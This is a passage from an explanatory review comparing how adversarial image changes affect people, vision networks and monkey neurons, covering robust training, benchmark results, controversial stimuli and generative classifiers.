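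At the smallest strength, 2 brightness steps, people chose the predicted version 52 per cent of the time. That bias is too small to detect in one person, whose score over 100 pairs would typically vary by 5 points through chance. The average over 389 people would vary by only about half a point, so the result is statistically solid even though the effect on each choice is tiny. A network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose the predicted version 85.3 per cent of the time.

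Inattention explains part of the difference between people and the network, since people who aren't paying attention choose at random. Veerabadran and colleagues think deeper differences matter more. People learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs, use vision for much more than naming objects, and see scenes as separate objects in three dimensions. The brain also has many feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

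When people compared two versions of a photograph, one altered using transformers and the other using convolutional networks, they tended to choose the transformers' version as more like the target class. The transformers' patterns followed the edges in the photograph more closely, so people may be responding to slight changes in outline. However, the difference in edge strength was only weakly related to which picture they chose (a correlation of 0.16).

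### Is the comparison fair?

Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to distinguish what a creature knows from what it manages to show. Dropping the toy may only reflect poor control of the hands. Firestone argues that people and networks can likewise give different answers because of superficial limits, and suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer:

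- Give the network human limits, such as blurred vision.
- Give people the network's limits, such as a fixed list of labels.
- Adapt the task to each of them where identical conditions would be misleading.

As an example of an adapted task, Firestone describes experiments with small patches cut from photographs. People's accuracy dropped suddenly when a patch became slightly too small, while a network's accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people, and when others chose patches to suit the network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

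A fair comparison can also confirm that people and networks differ. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that is easy for people. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted list of answers can explain that result.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that the change that switched a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon" was smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store it. The 0.007 usually quoted for the change is on the network's own scale of pixel values. A person looking at such a file sees the original panda, so we can't tell from their answer how they would respond to the change. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon even in a forced choice, but they think the limits of eyes and screens could be the reason.

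Those limits explain the panda but not most of the gap between people and networks. A change of 2 brightness steps reaches the screen, yet it moved people's choices by only 2 percentage points. Even at 16 steps, people made relatively few mistakes when asked to classify a single altered photograph. The artificial eye's blur also seems to matter less than Firestone suggested. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated its benefit with one example picture, but Veerabadran and colleagues later found that adding it did not reliably produce a strong increase in people's bias.

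Dujmović and colleagues raise two further objections to the idea that the limits of human eyesight are the main explanation. The same algorithm produced some fooling images that people could match to their labels and others that they couldn't, and nothing suggests that only the unmatched images depend on detail people can't see. Networks also make mistakes when an object has an unusual colour or pose, even though people can see these differences clearly.

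People and the network would still disagree if they had the same response options. A person who had to choose between "panda" and "gibbon" would say "panda". If an experimenter removed "panda" from the list, as Elsayed and colleagues did with the aeroplanes, people might slightly prefer "gibbon". But the network labelled the image "gibbon" with near certainty even though "panda" was among its options.

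The argument about response options works better for fooling images. Zhou and Firestone note that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog. A classifier can't express this difference, which makes the label "bagel" for a golden blob less strange. But that doesn't explain the network's confidence, since people choosing from 48 labels disagreed widely about most of the pictures.

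### A slight push against a large margin

A pattern can push people and networks in the same direction and still change only the network's label. If a network's logit for "omelette" is 2 higher than its logit for "cat", an attack that shifts the gap by 6 towards "cat" changes the label. For a person looking at the same picture, the evidence for "omelette" might be 100 units stronger than for "cat", and the pattern might shift that difference by only 1, so the person still sees an omelette.

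If the person instead has to say which of two altered omelettes looks more like a cat, the 100 units no longer matter, because both pictures show the same omelette and differ only by the shift of 1 unit. If the person's judgement varies randomly by 20 units (one standard deviation), they will choose the predicted picture 52 per cent of the time. With the same variation, they would call a single altered omelette a cat less than once in a million times. The units are invented, but they show how a person can have a bias of 2 percentage points when comparing two pictures and still almost never mislabel a single one.

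On this account, a faint pattern should have more influence when a picture is already ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues altered a picture of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. Unlike most of their altered pictures, it looked more like a dog even on long viewing. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures made to lie between two of a network's labels, such as "bird" and "monkey". The more people's answers to a picture varied, the longer they took to respond. The researchers then adjusted networks to match individual people's answers and used those networks to make pictures meant to steer the same people's choices.

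No direct replication of the four main studies seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment is by Reznik and colleagues, who asked 60 people to choose between two labels for pictures designed to make robust networks disagree. On average, two people chose the same label for a picture 81 per cent of the time. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, chose the same label as a person 67 per cent of the time. That is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but well below the agreement between people.

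The overlap is much smaller for ordinary photographs with faint changes. Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether the pictures that most influenced an independent network also most influenced people. The correlations in their three experiments were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. People and networks evidently share some sensitivity to these changes, but a network's response to a particular picture only weakly predicts how strongly that picture will affect a person.

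## Does robust training bring networks closer to human judgement?

The faint patterns that change an ordinary network's label move people's choices by only a few percentage points. Adversarial training makes a network ignore many of those patterns, so the changes that still alter its label often look like parts of another object instead of noise. In 2019, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues drew attention to this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, as did Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Researchers say such networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning the pixel changes that most affect their output also make visual sense to people.

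The earlier example with a coarse and a faint measurement of cats and dogs suggests why. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. The most accurate classifier gave the coarse measurement a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 40, so its gradient points almost entirely along the faint one, and the smallest change that flips the label alters something people can't see. Adversarial training lowers the faint measurement's weight. Once that weight is near zero, an attacker can change the label only by changing the coarse measurement, which people can see too.

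### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether these changes affect people. They started with photographs of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. For each photograph, they used projected gradient descent to find a change that made a ResNet-50 give either any wrong answer or a particular one. They used four networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training against changes of L2 length up to 1, 3 or 10.

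The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no burst of noise afterwards. People then chose among all nine animals without a time limit. They also estimated how often each person pressed a button at random and corrected for it.

People almost always still named the original animal when the changes came from the ordinary network, even at an L2 length of 30. Changes of that length from the network trained at length 3 led people to name something else in about 90 per cent of answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same length, had almost no effect.

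This is much stronger evidence than the small biases in earlier experiments. The original animal was always one of the options, and viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so neither a missing option nor too little viewing time can explain the result.

The changes are visible, however. A change of length 30 typically shifts each colour value by about 20 brightness steps, while people comparing two versions of a photograph can notice some patterns at 2 to 4 steps. Viewers probably answered "frog" because the picture now looked like one. The experiment shows that such a picture can lie surprisingly close to a photograph of a dog, given that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

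How surprising this is depends on whether one expected resistance to random noise to imply resistance to a well-chosen change. Gaziv and colleagues treat changes up to length 30 as a range in which people were presumed to be stable, because random noise of that length doesn't disturb them. But random noise is a weak test of resistance to well-chosen changes, in people or in networks. By the √n rule that Fawzi and colleagues derived for nearly flat boundaries, noise in a picture of this size has to be about 388 times as long as the most effective change to cross the boundary.

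People were also still harder to mislead than the networks. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tested a second robust network of the same design that had not been used to make the pictures. The changes had to be about twice as large for people to make the same share of errors as this network.

### Responses in the brain

Robust networks can also guide changes in brain activity. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects. On the first day, they measured how about ten recording sites responded to photographs, and overnight they fitted a network's features to those responses. They used the network to alter new photographs to raise activity at chosen sites and leave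 the others unchanged. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

One site produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones, although the researchers describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. When they aimed for arbitrary patterns across ten sites, the intended effect was about two and a half times the size of the side effects. The network predicted fairly well which patterns would be easy to produce but overestimated how strong the effects would be.

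Reznik and colleagues list this among results obtained with adversarially trained networks. They also cite 2026 work by Prince, Wang and colleagues, which found that such networks control monkeys' neurons more strongly than ordinary networks do. Without that comparison, success with a robust network wouldn't show that its robustness helped.

So far, the evidence about human brains is only computational. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. It used the features of 14 ordinary networks and several robust ones to predict activity in brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. The ordinary networks all predicted this activity about equally well.

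The networks differed more when the researchers altered the photographs slightly. A change of L2 length 5, too faint for people to detect in a pilot test, could move an ordinary network's prediction for a face far outside the normal range. The robust networks' predictions moved much less. Larger changes made with a robust network also made sense to people. Those aimed at the face area, for instance, made a picture look more like a face or less like one.

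McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks are better candidates for models of the brain. Their conclusion assumes that brain activity barely responds to changes people can't see. The monkey recordings give some reason to doubt this, since nearly imperceptible changes drove single sites well beyond their usual activity. Scanning people while they look at the altered pictures would settle the question, but they leave that to future experiments.

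### How robust are the best networks?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the highest known score is 73.7 per cent. The leaderboard's network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44 per cent, and an ordinary network scores zero.

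AutoAttack can overstate robustness. One network scored 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.1 under a stronger attack. Another dropped from 71.3 to 64.2 per cent.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the leading robust network on three tests. Only the CIFAR-10 figure accounts for stronger attacks, so the other two may be slightly too high.

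| Pictures | Largest change | Robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Best ordinary network, without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.7 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

Part of the gap between robust networks and the best ordinary network comes from differences in design. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every robust network to an ordinary one of the same or a very similar design, the robust networks scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average.

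The leaderboard has no networks newer than 2024 and omits some strong results. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, beat the ImageNet record of the time by 11.4 percentage points, using a much larger network and far more training pictures.

### Would more computing power be enough?

The researchers behind the top CIFAR-10 network asked how far this approach could go. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They then fitted formulas to the results. For training pictures of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

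loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90 per cent.

Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast chips of 2024. The best network took over 10^21, so the forecast assumes several hundred million times more computation than the experiments used. The exact figure therefore deserves little trust, but there is better evidence that the computation required is an obstacle, at least for this method.

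To find out why accuracy might level off below 100 per cent, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best network got wrong. They were right on about 64 per cent on average, and did clearly better on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled 44 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly. If people labelled all the other attacked test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5 per cent.

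The team classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because too few of the four raters recognised the labelled object. In 39 per cent of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. A picture of a horse, for example, might now look like some other animal to both. Standard scoring counts such an answer as a mistake by the network, even though most raters agreed with it.

These pictures support the idea that attacks on a robust network change what people see, but there are only about 280 of them. The team judged 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures (72 per cent) still recognisable, so a person could avoid most of the network's mistakes. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

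The human figure of 90.5 per cent is close to the limit the formula predicts, but this may be a coincidence. The formula describes increasingly large networks, each tested on pictures made to fool it, whereas the people saw pictures made to fool one particular network. The human figure is also a weak estimate because it comes from only three raters, all from the research team, looking at pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

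### Pictures built to divide networks

If two networks agree with people on nearly every photograph, we can't use photographs to tell which one is closer to human judgement. We can compare them using a picture that one labels "lion" and the other "garbage truck", because at most one of them will agree with a given viewer. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) called such pictures controversial stimuli.

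According to Reznik and colleagues, that study used digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and searched directly over pixel values. When a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one, which supports the case for robust training. The pictures that two robust networks disagreed about were often unrecognisable.

Reznik and colleagues wanted pictures that people could classify, so they searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The search adjusted 130 numbers, 128 for the generator's random input and two for the mixture of the two chosen classes. It looked for a picture x with a low value of

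−ln p₁(A | x) − ln p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks, and A and B are the labels they are supposed to give. If both networks give their label a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other only 0.1, the total is 2.31. The search therefore favours pictures on which both networks are confident and disagree.

The researchers used four robust ImageNet networks, which form six pairs, and eight labels, including "lion", "tailed frog" and "race car". They made three pictures for each pair of networks and each assignment of labels, 1,008 in all. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, so ten people judged each picture. For each picture, they chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

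The table shows how often each network matched individual people on the pictures aimed at it.

| Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Match with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 49.3 |

A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so people weren't just guessing.

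The four figures in the table average 50 per cent, as they must whatever people answer. The two networks always give a picture different labels, and people had to pick one of those two labels, so every answer matches exactly one network. The average is therefore not evidence that robust networks cannot predict how people classify these pictures.

No network was clearly closer to people's judgements than the others. The researchers simulated what would have happened if one of the four had been much closer, by generating answers from each network's own preferences in turn, with a realistic amount of variation between people. The network used to generate the answers scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38. With real people, the split between two networks was never more uneven than 58 to 42, and none of the six splits differed significantly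 from an even one.

The same caution applies to the pictures on which all ten viewers agreed. The networks matched people on 45 to 55 per cent of these, but their average on these pictures is also fixed. On a measure that also used the strength of each preference, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L corresponded weakly with people, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two transformers showed no statistically clear correspondence.

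### Networks that took no part in the search

The 17 other robust networks, which came from RobustBench, provide a better test because their average does not have to be 50 per cent. They matched individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The networks' score was a little over halfway between the 50 per cent expected by guessing and the human level. The best of the 17 reached 73.2 per cent.

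More robust networks did not clearly agree more with people. Agreement with people had no statistically significant correlation with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or network size. But with 17 networks, a correlation would have to be around 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected.

The comparison may also be somewhat biased against the networks. The search selected pictures on which robust ImageNet networks disagree, and the 17 networks were trained on the same photographs against the same kind of attack. If such networks share weaknesses, these pictures will expose more of them than an arbitrary set of strange pictures would. People may have weaknesses of their own, but the search did not select pictures on which people disagree.

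The experiment shows that robust training isn't enough to reach human agreement. It can't show whether robust training brought the networks closer to people than ordinary training would have, because all 21 networks were robust.

### Decisions read from the visual cortex

A comparison with monkeys gave a less favourable result, and it did include ordinary networks. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. Their measure works like this:

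1. Choose two categories, such as cars and planes.
2. Find the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separates them.
3. Use this sum to score each picture, so that a high score means "more like a plane".
4. Do the same with the features of a network or of another monkey.
5. Within each category, calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

A high correlation means the same cars look most like planes to both observers. They can classify every picture correctly and still have a low correlation. The method corrects for noise by checking how well two halves of the same set of neurons, or of the same network's features, agree.

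The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 ordinary ImageNet networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks resembled one another much more closely, with a correlation of 0.69. Adversarial training seems to have led them to a common way of separating the categories that differs from the monkeys' way.

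These figures come from only two animals, with 100 neurons recorded from each. In the experiment that steered monkeys' neurons, the researchers first fitted the network's features to each animal's responses, which let them pick out whatever features the brain shares. Qian and colleagues instead let each network use the features that best separate the categories, whether or not the brain relies on them. A robust network may therefore contain many brain-like features without giving them the same importance as the brain does.

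### Why both sets of results can be true

The min-max objective only covers changes within a set distance of the training photographs. For the robust ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, the limit was 4/255 per colour value, which allows an L2 distance of at most 6.1. The generated pictures didn't have to lie that close to any photograph. Beyond the limit, the training provides no information about where the boundary between lions and garbage trucks should be. Reznik and colleagues give this as the main reason why a robust network's categories can still differ from people's.

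Exceeding the training limit can't be the whole explanation, because the changes that altered people's answers also went far beyond it. Gaziv and colleagues trained their best guide network against changes of length 3 but altered the photographs by up to 30. The training objective didn't guarantee that people would respond to changes that large.

The two experiments also selected their pictures differently. Suppose two networks and a person share some evidence s, which is positive for "lion" and negative for "truck". Each also uses some evidence of its own, so their totals are s + u₁, s + u₂ and s + h. An attack that pushes the first network towards "lion" will raise both s and u₁. The person responds to s but not to u₁, so the picture looks more like a lion to them as well.

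A search for disagreement has to make the first network's total positive and the second's negative, which it can do with s at 0, u₁ at 5 and u₂ at −5. The person's answer then depends on h, which the search didn't control, so it will match each network about half the time. This could happen even if the networks shared most of their evidence with people. In the real experiment, the shared evidence can't have cancelled out completely, because the 17 other networks matched people so often.

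On this account, robust training increases the share of a network's evidence that people also use, but the network still relies on a good deal of evidence that people don't use. Two findings fit this account. People recognise more model metamers from robust networks than from standard ones, though still fewer than they recognise photographs. The pictures that robust networks accept for a label also spread over fewer dimensions than those accepted by standard networks, but over many more than photographs do.

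The kind of robustness may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against L-infinity changes were significantly worse at steering people's answers than those trained against L2 changes. Reznik and colleagues used only L-infinity-trained networks in their experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated it with L2-trained ones.

### Other ways to bring networks closer to people

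A generative classifier learns what pictures of each category look like, instead of only how to separate the categories. It then compares the labels with Bayes' rule:

p(label | x) = p(x | label) × p(label) / p(x)

Researchers can build an image classifier from a program that generates pictures from text. Many such programs work by removing noise. A researcher can therefore add noise to a photograph, run the program to remove it under the description "a cat" and again under "a dog", and choose the description with which the program restores the photograph better.

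Models that estimate how likely a picture is can give pictures of house numbers a higher density than the photographs they learned from. That problem is less serious here, because a classifier compares how likely the same picture is under different labels. Anything that makes the picture more likely under all of them, such as smooth local patterns, cancels out.

In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) tested classifiers made from text-to-image programs. According to a summary by Reznik and colleagues, these classifiers relied on shape much as people do, came close to human accuracy on unusual pictures, and made errors similar to people's. In the earlier work with controversial digits and small photographs, classifiers that were at least partly generative also predicted people's answers better than purely discriminative ones did.

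Reznik and colleagues regard it as an open question whether generative classifiers draw more human-like boundaries between ImageNet's categories. Generative classifiers are also slow. A simple version tests each label separately, so it must run a large program at least 1,000 times to classify one ImageNet picture. Bayes' rule still makes the probabilities of the listed labels add up to one, so static can get a confident label unless the system also checks whether the picture is likely under any of them.

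Networks can also be trained on human judgements directly. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate people's judgements of which pictures are similar. They used it to adjust other large vision networks, which then matched people better on several similarity tasks and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Such judgements can teach a network that a lion is more like a frog than like a truck, which it can't learn from separate labels alone.

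Similarity judgements mostly concern recognisable pictures of objects, so tuning a network on them may constrain its behaviour on stranger pictures as little as adversarial training does. Tuning can also favour one kind of similarity over another, as it did with the robust version of CLIP.

Networks can be trained on brain recordings instead of people's answers. Qian and colleagues describe work from 2022 by Dapello, Kar and colleagues, who trained networks to reproduce responses from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. The networks became more robust and agreed more with people's classifications. By contrast, the nine networks trained for robustness came no closer to the monkeys' decisions.
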